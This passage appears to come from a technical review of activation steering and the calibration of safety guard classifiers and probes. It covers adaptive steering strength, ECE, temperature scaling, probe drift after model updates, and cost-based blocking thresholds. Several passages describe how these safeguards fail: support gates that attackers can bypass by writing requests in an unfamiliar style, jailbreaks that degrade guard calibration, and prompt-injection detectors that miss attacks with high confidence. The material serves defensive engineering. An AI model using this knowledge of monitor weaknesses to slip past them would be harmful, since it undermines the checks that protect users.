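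Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues have good evidence that dynamic scaling works better than a fixed strength. For each method, they chose the strength that minimised toxicity while keeping the loss of fluency and general knowledge within a limit. In Qwen 2.5 (1.5B), the toxicity score fell from 25.5% to 13.7% with a fixed vector and to 8.6% with scaling. In Gemma 2 (2B), it fell from 18.5% to 4.5% with a fixed vector and to 3.5% with scaling, and in Qwen 2.5 (7B), from 29.4% to 14.2% and 9.8% respectively.

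The detectors were trained on the average activations of only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Their calibration was also tested on averages, using 600 other comments, but in use they are applied to single tokens (words or pieces of words). In toxic posts where people had marked the toxic words, the detectors ranked a toxic token above a harmless one 70% to 76% of the time. That is useful for deciding where to steer more strongly, but calibration on whole comments does not establish that a token scored at 0.8 is toxic 80% of the time.

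### Adding confidence in the direction itself

Several of these methods have an add-on that carries some extraction confidence. Gao and colleagues optionally skip any layer whose probe falls below a set accuracy on validation data, 0.7 for one dataset and 0.8 for another. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried a graded version. If $A$ is the cross-validated accuracy of a layer's detector, they multiply that layer's strength by

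$$\pi = \max(0,\ 2A - 1).$$

A detector that guesses at random gets a factor of 0, one with 80% accuracy gets 0.6, and a perfect one gets 1.

The factor $\pi$ would reduce steering to almost zero when the detector is uninformative, which the basic method does not do. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added heavy noise to the training activations, the detector's output settled around 0.5, so the method steered every input at about half strength. They describe this as a safe fallback because the trade-off between toxicity and ability was no worse than with ordinary steering, but it is a strange response to an uninformative detector.

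In their main toxicity experiment, the factor left the trade-off about the same and required a larger global strength. The factor also matched a hand-tuned accuracy cutoff when they steered an image generator. The benefit was one fewer setting to tune, which fits the earlier point that a search over $\alpha$ can absorb a multiplier. Cross-validated accuracy, like any test on held-out data of the same kind, cannot reveal a confound.

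Hedström and colleagues test the outcome instead. They try $K$ candidate limits on $N$ calibration examples that played no part in training the probe, and accept a limit only if it raises accuracy by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\eta)}{2N}},$$

where $\eta$ is the accepted chance of a false result, 0.01 in their experiments. If no candidate passes, they do not steer at all. With 10 candidates and 500 examples, accuracy has to rise by 8.7 points. Even that may be too lenient. The formula is Hoeffding's bound for quantities between 0 and 1, whereas steering can change the score on a question by −1, 0 or 1, and for that range the same inequality requires twice the margin, about 17 points. A small calibration set will therefore lead to abstention unless steering works very well. This is costly when the benefit is real but modest, though it does protect against a direction that a probe reads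 well and the model ignores.

AUSteer puts extraction confidence at the centre. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, change at most 100 single dimensions of the activations instead of adding a vector with thousands. For each dimension they count the contrast pairs in which its value is higher in the positive example and those in which it is lower. If $r_i$ is the larger of the two shares, the new value is

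$$\hat{x}_i = x_i(1 \pm \alpha r_i),$$

with a plus sign if the value is usually higher in the positive examples and a minus sign if it is usually lower. A dimension that separates 95 of 100 pairs is scaled by $0.95\alpha$, and one that separates 70 by $0.70\alpha$. The current input affects the size of the change only through $x_i$, so the method carries no detection confidence.

In Gemma2-9B, AUSteer averaged 83.96% accuracy on five reasoning and maths tasks. Giving all the chosen dimensions the same strength lowered accuracy by 0.92 points, while choosing the dimensions at random lowered it by 4.88. Consistency across pairs was much more useful for choosing dimensions than for setting their strengths. This makes sense because the selected dimensions all have high shares and their weights differ little.

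The shares are also too high when there are few pairs, because the method picks the best of thousands of dimensions. With 20 pairs, a dimension unrelated to the property will separate at least 16 of them in the same direction about 1.2% of the time. In a layer with 4,096 such dimensions, about 48 would do so by luck. With 100 pairs, practically none would separate at least 80. An engineer with few pairs should select dimensions on one half of the data and measure their consistency on the other half.

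### Steering less on unfamiliar inputs

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* introduces COBRAS, which uses data support, unlike the rules so far. The lengths of activations vary little within a layer, so COBRAS treats activations as points on a sphere and changes only their direction. It moves each activation in small steps towards examples of the desired behaviour and away from examples of the undesired behaviour, recalculating which way to move after each step. Nearby examples get more weight. The weights also depend on a Schrödinger bridge, a fitted plan for turning the undesired set of activations into the desired set while departing as little as possible from random drift.

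The total angle that an activation travels is

$$T \times s \times g \times \theta_0.$$

Here $T$ is a global strength, $\theta_0$ is the starting angle between the activation and the axis from the undesired mean to the desired mean, $s$ is the alignment coefficient and $g$ is the support gate.

The alignment coefficient carries detection confidence. If $a$ is the cosine between the activation and the axis, then

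$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\kappa a}}.$$

With the paper's default of $\kappa = 20$, a cosine of −0.05 gives $s = 0.88$, a cosine of 0 gives 0.5, and a cosine of 0.05 gives 0.12. An activation that already points towards the desired behaviour hardly moves. The slope $\kappa$ is chosen rather than fitted to labelled cases, so an $s$ of 0.88 does not mean an 88% chance that the input needs steering, even though the formula has the shape of a probability.

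The support gate starts from a score for how close the prompt lies to both the desired and the undesired examples. COBRAS compares this score with the scores of a reference set of ordinary prompts. If $r$ now stands for the share of reference prompts with better support than the current one, the gate is

$$g = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-r}{1-p}\right).$$

The setting $p$ determines where the reduction begins. With $p = 0.7$, a prompt at the median of the reference set has $r = 0.5$ and gets full strength. The gate falls to 0.5 at $r = 0.85$ and 0.1 at $r = 0.97$, and a prompt with less support than every reference prompt gets no steering. With $s = 0.5$ and $T = 0.65$, steering moves an activation at right angles to the axis by 29 degrees if its prompt is familiar, but by only 3 degrees if $r = 0.97$.

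An engineer can calculate in advance how much the gate will weaken steering on familiar inputs. If new prompts resemble the reference set, $r$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average gate is $(1+p)/2$. For $p = 0.7$ this is 85%, and the measured average was 85.1% in both models tested on TruthfulQA, the question set used to fit the steering. On GSM8K, the average gate was 7.3% in LLaMA3.1-8B and 0.0% in Mistral-7B.

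The main comparison covers four models and three tasks, with these results:

| Model | Preferred to the unsteered model (helpfulness) | Truthful and informative, unsteered → COBRAS | Toxicity score, unsteered → COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 52.8% | 29.1% → 40.3% | 0.255 → 0.138 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1% | 36.9% → 66.4% | 0.207 → 0.096 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 59.7% | 43.0% → 68.1% | 0.218 → 0.107 |
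| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.9% | 64.8% → 69.7% | 0.194 → 0.114 |

COBRAS had the best average on the main measure in 11 of the 12 comparisons with seven other steering methods, though its lead was sometimes smaller than the variation between runs. The exception was toxicity in Falcon-7B, where a fixed vector did best, at 0.076, but made the text much less fluent. The support gate was off in all of these tests, so they are evidence only for the rest of the method.

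Removing one component at a time shows which ones matter. On LLaMA3.1-8B with the gate on, 63.6% of answers were truthful and informative. Setting $s$ to 1 for every input cut this to 34.3%, mostly because the answers became uninformative. Some of that loss came from stronger steering, so a second test kept $s$ at 1 but lowered $T$ until the average step matched the original. The score recovered only to 50.4%. This is the clearest evidence here that varying the strength with detection confidence beats a constant strength of the same average size. Replacing the Schrödinger bridge weights with equal weights lowered the score by only 0.7 points, which is within the noise.

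Removing the support gate raised the target score to 67.6% but cut GSM8K accuracy from 49.5% to 0.6%, even though the alignment coefficient was still active. Detection confidence therefore did not protect accuracy on inputs unlike the fitting data, presumably because the cosine with the axis means little for such inputs.

The same paper also tests a simpler gate that works with any steering method. It measures the distance $\rho$ from the prompt's activation to its 32nd nearest undesired example and multiplies the method's displacement by

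$$\frac{1}{1 + (\rho/\rho_{\text{ref}})^{200}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference distance. In LLaMA3.1-8B, where the unsteered model scored 43.0% on the target task and 48.7% on GSM8K, the results were:

| Method | Truthful and informative, without gate → with gate | GSM8K accuracy, without gate → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | 61.0% → 58.6% | 15.8% → 48.9% |
| ODESteer | 62.5% → 58.2% | 20.4% → 49.5% |
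| SphericalSteer | 63.5% → 61.7% | 1.0% → 47.3% |
| COBRAS | 68.1% → 63.6% | 1.3% → 47.7% |

With the gate, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, returned to the unsteered 61.6% for all four methods. The gate therefore restored nearly all of the lost general ability while lowering performance on the target task by 1.8 to 4.5 points. This is a very good tradeoff, and it did not depend on how the method chose its steering direction.

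Although the gate is nominally graded, it works almost like an on/off switch. With an exponent of 200, a prompt 1% closer than the reference distance gets 88% of the push and one 1% farther away gets 12%, so the result depends heavily on the reference distance. The default was the 98th percentile of distances among the undesired examples. Moving it to the 99.5th percentile cut LLaMA3.1-8B's GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. In Mistral-7B, the 98th percentile blocked most of the benefit on the target task, and the 99.5th restored it without lowering GSM8K accuracy. COBRAS's own gate was less sensitive to its setting in LLaMA3.1-8B, where raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered GSM8K accuracy from 49.7% to 43.6%.

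Some of this success may come from the format of the prompts. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts included worked examples and the TruthfulQA prompts did not, so a gate could recognise them without detecting their subject. On two sets of trivia questions that used the same instruction as TruthfulQA, the gate let through much more of the push, an average of 50% and 31% in LLaMA3.1-8B. A maths problem in the TruthfulQA format might get less protection than these results suggest.

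A support gate also falls back on the unsteered model when support is low, which is the right default if steering is an optional improvement. But if steering is what stops the model from helping with an attack, the gate removes that safeguard from any harmful request in an unfamiliar style, and an attacker can choose the style. For such uses, low support is a reason to send the request to another check as well as to steer less.

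No method described here combines all three kinds of confidence, but an engineer could do so by multiplying the steering strength by the shrinkage factor, the detection probability and the support gate. With values of 0.94, 0.9 and 0.1, the result would be 8.5% of full strength. The global strength would need retuning afterwards, since even three moderate factors of 0.8 cut the steering strength to about half.

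### When the gate misfires in a new domain

A gate can make steering worse if its signal shifts between domains. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used CAST's standard search procedure to set its threshold on harmful and harmless prompts, then tested it on maths. The threshold triggered steering towards refusal on many of the maths problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.6% to 0.4% for Llama-3.1 and from 82.9% to 1.1% for Qwen2.5.

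Grading the strength does not solve this on its own. AdaSteer, which adjusts its strength to each input, kept 71.8% accuracy in Llama-3.1 but fell to 7.4% in Qwen2.5. A yes/no gate does not always fail, either. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted CAST to toxicity, Qwen 2.5 (7B) kept all of its accuracy on MMLU. The result depends on whether the signal still means the same thing on the new inputs, which an engineer can check only by running the gate on ordinary traffic from every domain the model will serve.

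Kwon and colleagues propose a steadier signal, the cosine between the activation and a refusal direction, averaged over all layers. Their method, ALTSTEER, steers when this average is positive, turning bare refusals into refusals that also explain the problem and suggest a safe alternative. In Qwen2.5, a single-layer gate fired on nearly every input, and only 39% of the prompts that triggered it were harmful, compared with 99% for the averaged gate. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed within half a point of the unsteered model's.

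In exchange for this reliability, the averaged gate missed 23% of harmful prompts in Llama-3.1 and 19% in Qwen2.5. The misses may well be the worst cases, the harmful prompts that the model would answer. The refusal direction contrasts harmful prompts that the model refused with ones it answered, so a prompt that the model is about to answer will tend to score low and leave the gate closed. ALTSTEER left refusal rates almost unchanged in Llama-3.1, which is consistent with this explanation. Such a gate is suitable for improving refusals but would be a poor way to decide when to add them.

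### Detectable but not correctable

All the per-input rules assume that a stronger push corrects more. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found a case where none of the strengths they tested worked. They trained probes to recognise wrong answers to 500 trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The best probe scored a wrong answer higher than a right one 73% of the time. They then steered each model along the direction from its own best probe at six strengths, from three standard deviations one way to three the other. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

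The result is weaker evidence against steering in general than it looks. Roy and colleagues steered at a single layer and a single position, just before the answer began, while most of the methods above steer throughout the response. Their steering corrected none of the models' roughly 2,400 wrong answers, although even random disturbance might have corrected a few. This suggests that the steering either barely changed the answers or broke them.

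Another, simpler explanation is that the model may not know the answer, which better steering would not fix. A model that never learned who won a race cannot produce the name, however clearly its activations show that it is guessing. Steering can only bring out what the model can already do. That may be why it works on toxicity, where the model can easily write something else, and on TruthfulQA, where many of the false answers are popular misconceptions and the model may have learned the truth as well.

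A probe's reading cannot show whether steering changed the text. Gao and colleagues moved the probe readings to the target in every case, but this was close to guaranteed because they calculated the steering adjustment from the same probe they used to measure success. To check the text itself, they had a language model separately judge the sentiment of the responses.

An engineer should therefore measure the response to steering by trying several strengths on held-out inputs and scoring the outputs. If the behaviour does not change at any strength that leaves the text fluent, the right strength is zero, however confident the detector is. The detector may still be useful for other purposes. Roy and colleagues' probes could flag a likely error before the model started writing, which leaves time to look up the answer or pass the question to a stronger model.

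## Checking whether classifier confidence can be trusted

Any tool that varies its response with a classifier's probability needs that probability to be calibrated. Engineers test calibration on many messages with known labels, because a single message is either harmful or harmless and cannot show whether the probability was calibrated.

### From output words to a probability

A guard built on a language model computes a raw score for every word it could generate next. The rescaling mentioned earlier uses only two of these scores, $z_u$ for "unsafe" and $z_s$ for "safe":

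$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_u - z_s)}}.$$

The "unsafe" probability $p$ depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.95 when the "unsafe" score is 3 higher. The guard's confidence in its own verdict is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, so it is never below 0.5.

The formula uses only the probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe". If a guard model assigns 2% probability to "unsafe", 1% to "safe" and 97% to other words, the formula still returns 0.67. Before using the result, an engineer should check that the two labels together have most of the probability.

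### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, the engineer sorts labelled predictions into bins of similar confidence, often ten or fifteen of equal width. The diagram plots each bin's share of correct predictions against its average confidence. A calibrated classifier produces points along the diagonal, and an overconfident one produces points below it.

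Suppose a guard makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.95 and 80 of them are correct. The gap is 0.15. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over all bins, weighting each by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of predictions. If the same guard also makes 300 predictions at 0.70 and 210 are correct, that bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE is $(100/400) \times 0.15$, or 0.0375. Some papers write this as a percentage, 3.75%.

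Small test sets make ECE too high. A perfectly calibrated guard that makes 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence will usually get a few more or fewer than 80 right, so chance alone creates an average gap of about 0.03 between its accuracy and its confidence. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, these chance errors do not cancel between bins. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a content moderation benchmark, reduces the problem by pooling about 1,400 items from seven older benchmarks.

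### Why a low ECE is not enough

A calibrated guard is still useless if it gives every input the same score. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are harmful, and a guard calls every input safe with a confidence of 0.99. It is right 9,900 times, so its accuracy equals its confidence and its ECE is zero, but it misses all 100 harmful inputs. Engineers therefore also need to measure how well the scores separate harmful inputs from harmless ones.

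*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves a general version of this for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in an email or other text for a model to follow. If a detector gives $m$ attacks among $N$ inputs a probability near zero, these confident misses add at most $m/N$ to the ECE, so they affect it less when attacks are rarer. Prompt-Guard-2, a detector from Meta, had an ECE of 0.062 on a set of 60 harmful injections and 778 clean documents. A detector that gave every input a score of zero would have done almost as well, at 0.072. On the injections alone, Prompt-Guard-2's ECE was 0.907, so it gave them an average attack probability of only about 0.09.

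Biswas calls this second figure a calibration error, but it measures how low a detector scores attacks. A high value matters a great deal for safety, but it does not show that the detector's probabilities are wrong for the whole mix of inputs. For example, the guard that passes everything is perfectly calibrated, yet its value on harmful inputs alone would be 0.99.

When the three detectors in Biswas's study missed attacks, their average confidence was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every type of attack with enough misses to measure, while the share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The thresholds may explain some of this confidence. A miss is an attack that scores below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.01, every miss has a confidence above 99%.

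Hu's results show the same problem in general-purpose models that decide whether to flag a piece of text. Half of the items were harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ECE, at 0.368, and missed only 8% of the harmful items, but it flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Choosing between these two models by ECE alone would favour the one that missed almost seven times as many harmful items.

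Negative log-likelihood reacts more strongly to confident errors than ECE does. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The value of $-\log p$ is 0.7 when $p$ is 0.5, 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01, and 9.2 when $p$ is 0.0001. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guards on seven datasets. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 had almost the same average ECE, 0.126 and 0.127, but their negative log-likelihoods were 0.50 and 1.69. Llama Guard 4 must have made some extremely confident mistakes that had little effect on its ECE.

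Lek and colleagues also use an overconfident error rate, the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with confidence above 90%. This rate would be 20% for the 100 predictions at 0.95, and only 1% for the guard that passes everything. The second figure is low because the denominator includes the harmless inputs. The rate also combines false alarms with misses. To track confident misses, an engineer can instead measure the share of harmful inputs that a guard passes with high confidence, which is 100% for the guard that passes everything.

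### How well calibrated are guards?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that the open guard WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. ECE also varied widely between datasets for the same model. Llama-Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on a set of prompts from OpenAI and 68.1% on HarmBench, which contains only harmful prompts.

Calibration on prompts was much worse for jailbreaks, which are prompts that an attacker has rewritten to get past a model's safeguards. The average ECE of the six guards that classify prompts rose from 21% on ordinary benchmarks to 51% on jailbreaks. WildGuard still classified the jailbreaks well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. For the nine guards that classify responses, the average ECE was about the same with jailbreaks (20%) as without them (21%). Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks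 change prompts more than they change responses. If so, a service under attack should give more weight to a guard's confidence about the response than about the prompt.

LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues introduced in 2026, computes its probability differently. It masks some of the words in a text and predicts them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. If the actual words are more likely under the second assumption, the text is probably unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods replaces $z_u - z_s$ in the formula above.

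LLaDA-Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0875, compared with 0.1091 for WildGuard and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Its overconfident error rate was also low, while Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher. But more than half of LLaDA-Guard's lead over WildGuard in average ECE came from one dataset, PHTest, whose prompts are all harmless, though many sound dangerous. WildGuard was better calibrated on two of the other six datasets. Llama Guard 3, an older model that predicts the label directly, came close to LLaDA-Guard with an average ECE of 0.0951. The new method may well help, but its advantage is smaller than the comparison with Qwen3Guard suggests.

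ECE also depends on the test data, so the difference between 0.0875 and the 14.4% from 2024 doesn't show that guards have become much better calibrated. WildGuard averaged 14.4% on Liu and colleagues' prompts, 10.9% on Lek and colleagues' datasets and 9.2% on Hu's, although the guard had not changed. Llama Guard 3's figures on the same three tests were 16.1%, 9.5% and 15.5%. Because even which guard is better calibrated varies by test, an engineer can learn little from a published ECE about how a guard will do on other traffic.

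Dedicated guards seem better calibrated than general-purpose models. On benchmarks that did not overlap with the guards' known training data, Hu found an average ECE of 0.13 for four guards, compared with 0.205 for the general models. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but ShieldGemma missed 50% of the harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which probably explains many of its misses.

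Some guards' verdicts on a response depend partly on the prompt, which is a failure of extraction. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe response with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one, then had each guard judge only the response. The unsafe prompt raised the rate of "unsafe" verdicts by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The rate hardly changed for guards with separate templates for prompts and responses, such as NemoGuard. Rescaling the probabilities would not fix this error, because it depends on the prompt.

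### Pooling changes the calibration of probes

A probe that classifies a whole text has to combine activations from many tokens. The simplest way is to average them. An attention probe learns how much to weight each token and takes the weighted average. A covariance probe measures how features of the activations vary together. It projects each token's activation onto two small sets of learned directions, multiplies the results in pairs, and averages the products over all tokens.

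*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared attention and covariance probes that predicted whether an 8-billion-parameter model's forecasts of news events would prove correct. The model had been trained for forecasting. Both types of probe separated correct forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident and the covariance probes were far better calibrated. Comparing only how well the probes ranked the forecasts would not have shown this difference in calibration.

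The best covariance probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044. The model's own stated confidence ranked the forecasts just as well but had an ECE of 0.093. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. On questions from sources outside the training data, the probe's ECE rose to 0.064 for sports and 0.140 for Al Jazeera news, but it was still better calibrated than the stated confidence in both cases.

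Attention pooling did badly in some cases, but in GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model, an attention probe had an ECE of 0.102, close to the 0.097 of the best-calibrated probe of any type. These probes predicted correctness, so a probe for harm might behave differently. It is sensible to compare the calibration of several designs on the task at hand, especially if a graded tool will use the probe's output.

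### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects general overconfidence with a single number, the temperature $T$:

1. Collect labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training.
2. Record the difference between its two raw scores, $z_u - z_s$, for each example.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood when it divides all of these differences.
4. Divide the difference by this $T$ for every new input before converting it to a probability.

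A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. In the first example, 80% of the predictions made at 0.95 were correct, and a temperature of 2.12 lowers 0.95 to 0.80. It also lowers 0.99 to 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.55. No probability crosses 0.5 and the inputs keep the same ranking, so a guard that blocks at 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. But a graded tool will act differently. Under the dynamic scaling described earlier, a steering push would fall from 95% of full strength to 80%.

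Hu fitted a temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.035. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.368 to 0.118, but the model remained poorly calibrated, probably because it flagged nearly everything. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, which cannot correct a strong lean towards one answer.

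### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration corrects such a lean, and it needs no labelled examples:

1. Give the guard its usual instructions, but put a blank space where the user's text would go.
2. Record the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" for this empty input.
3. For each real input, divide each label's probability by its value for the empty input.
4. Rescale the two results so that they sum to one.

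Llama-Guard gave the empty input a 75.5% probability of being safe and 24.5% of being unsafe. Suppose it gives a real prompt 60% and 40%. Dividing these by the empty-input probabilities gives $0.60/0.755 = 0.79$ and $0.40/0.245 = 1.63$, and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 33% safe and 67% unsafe. The verdict changes from safe to unsafe, a change that temperature scaling could not have made.

The correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by a fixed factor, about 3 for Llama-Guard. WildGuard gave the empty input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so its factor is about 200. The correction would raise a WildGuard score of 2% unsafe to 80%. But near-certainty that an empty message is safe is reasonable and need not reflect a bias that affects real messages.

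### How much the two methods repaired

Liu and colleagues tested both methods under harder conditions than Hu did. They fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to all the other datasets. Averaging their results over the guards gives these values of ECE:

| Test | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts (6 guards) | 21.1% | 20.5% | 21.5% |
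| Jailbreak prompts (6 guards) | 50.8% | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Ordinary responses (9 guards) | 21.3% | 19.8% | 26.4% |
| Responses to jailbreaks (9 guards) | 20.3% | 18.1% | 24.6% |

Temperature scaling slightly reduced expected calibration error (ECE) in every row of the results table. On ordinary prompts, contextual calibration lowered ECE for five of the six guards by only 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points, and it raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. It helped most on jailbreaks, but the corrected probabilities were still very poorly calibrated. Liu and colleagues describe contextual calibration as impressively effective for prompts, which seems too generous.

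Part of the difference from Hu's results comes from the data used to fit the temperature. On one benchmark, Liu and colleagues got better calibration with temperatures fitted on 100 examples from the same collection than with temperatures fitted on 450 examples from XSTest. Llama-Guard's ECE on prompts was 28.6% without correction, 26.0% with the XSTest temperature and 19.9% with the temperature from matching data. On responses, the XSTest temperature raised Llama-Guard3's ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the matching one lowered it to 8.6%. Liu and colleagues also capped the temperature at 5, which may have limited the improvement, since five of Hu's six models needed a higher one.

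### When the inputs change

A temperature fitted on one kind of input will be wrong for another if the classifier's accuracy differs. Suppose 80% of predictions made with 0.95 confidence were correct when the engineer fitted the temperature of 2.12, but only 60% are correct on new traffic. The corrected confidence is still 0.80, which is now 0.20 too high, and lowering it to 0.60 would take a temperature of about 7.3. If fewer than half of the predictions are correct, no temperature will work, because temperature scaling can't bring confidence below 0.5.

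Contextual calibration fails because it bases its correction on an empty input, so the correction never adapts to what users send. With Llama-Guard2, it cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 34.7% to 18.8% on a benchmark where 65% of the prompts were harmful, but raised it from 13.7% to 39.4% on one where 31% were. Pushing every score towards "unsafe" tends to help when harmful prompts are common and the guard model misses many of them. Harmful prompts are rare in most services, so the same push would mainly raise the "unsafe" scores of harmless messages.

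Unlabelled traffic is not enough to check a guard's confidence. Suppose a guard's average probability of harm rises from 0.1 in May to 0.2 in June. Users may have sent more harmful messages, or the guard may have started to overrate harmless ones, and there is no way to tell which from the scores alone. Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which estimates a guard's bias from its average score on unlabelled data. On a benchmark with only harmful prompts, it raised Llama-Guard3's expected calibration error (ECE) from 7.6% to 24.9%, because it treated the high scores as a bias to remove.

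Confidence can also stay high when inputs become nearly meaningless. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, and then added noise to new embeddings. At the strongest noise, expected calibration error rose from 1.2% to 22.6%, and predictions with 90% confidence were right only 56% of the time. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

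Sahoo and colleagues present this as evidence that tiny changes from a model update can ruin a classifier, but the noise they added was much larger than they suggest. They describe noise of magnitude 0.02 as a drift of about one degree. Their formula for random noise applies that magnitude to each of at least 896 dimensions, so the total shift is about 60% as long as the embedding. The strongest noise is more than four times as long as the embedding. The experiment is better evidence that a classifier can be confident about meaningless inputs than that ordinary updates cause such failures.

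### When the model changes

A probe also receives new inputs when developers update the model whose activations it reads, even if users send the same messages. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested this on 16 real updates of public models. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to the updated model. They tested some updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

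The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as often as before, with a change of at most 0.6 percentage points. An update can raise nearly all the scores together, which preserves their order but pushes many harmless prompts over the threshold. A developer who checked only the ranking would have thought every probe was fine.

To correct the false-alarm rate, Shire and Kim used the updated model to rescore the harmless prompts that had set the original threshold, then moved the threshold until it again flagged 1% of them. In all nine comparisons where they report this test, the rate returned to its target. The method needs no new labels because the developer already knows that these prompts are harmless. But it corrects only the false-alarm rate, and only for traffic that resembles those prompts. It does not show how many harmful prompts the classifier now misses, or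 whether a score of 0.8 still means an 80% chance of harm. Shire and Kim also cite a proof, from work on probes that predict a model's errors, that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can be calibrated for every update.

Checking for confident misses therefore requires fresh labels, and randomly sampling all traffic is an inefficient way to get them. If 1% of traffic is harmful, 1,000 random messages will contain only about ten harmful ones. Sampling only from messages that the guard passed with high confidence is more efficient. If reviewers label 300 of these at random and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 1%. In a service that passes a million such messages a day, a 1% limit still allows nearly 10,000 confident misses, so establishing a usefully low limit may take thousands of labels.

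## Choosing thresholds from costs and error limits

Even with a trustworthy probability of harm, a service has to decide how high that probability must be before it blocks a message. It can base this threshold on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, or it can limit how often one of them happens.

### The expected-cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a message is harmful, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of blocking a harmless message and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of passing a harmful one. Blocking is a mistake only if the message is harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. The expected cost of passing is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Blocking is cheaper when

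$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The common threshold of 0.5 is right only if a miss and a false block are equally bad. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. Of every 51 messages that score exactly at that threshold, 50 are harmless, and the service accepts those false blocks because missing the one harmful message would be as bad as all of them together.

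Overconfidence can easily reverse a decision at such a low threshold. Suppose a guard gives a message a 0.01 probability of harm, but 5% of messages with that score are harmful. Using the guard's estimate, the expected cost is 0.5 for passing the message and 0.99 for blocking it, so the service passes it. The true expected costs are 2.5 for passing and 0.95 for blocking. A reliability diagram with ten equal bins would hide this error, because confidences of 0.95 and 0.99 in "safe" fall into the same bin. Labeling a few hundred messages with scores near the threshold is a better check. Among 300 messages scored at 0.01, about 3 should be harmful if the guard is right and about 15 if the true rate is 5%. Errors far from the threshold don't affect the decision. If the guard gives a message a 0.90 probability of harm when the true probability is 0.60, the service would block it at either value.

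The score at which a guard should block also depends on the share of messages that are harmful. Many benchmarks are about half harmful, and a guard calibrated on one will greatly overstate the risk in a service where only 1% of messages are harmful. If harmful and harmless messages otherwise look the same in both places, the odds of harm at any given score are 99 times lower in the service. A score of 0.5 then means a 0.01 probability of harm, and the service should block at a score of about 0.67 to apply a probability threshold of 0.02.

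### When the spread of a probability matters

Sometimes the probability of harm $p$ is itself uncertain. Suppose 30% of one kind of message is known to be harmful, while for another kind there is an even chance that the rate is 0% or 60%. The average is 0.3 in both cases, and only the average matters for a single yes/no choice with fixed costs, because the expected cost of each action is linear in $p$. If blocking a harmless message costs 1 and passing a harmful one costs 50, the expected cost for either kind is 0.7 for blocking and 15 for passing.

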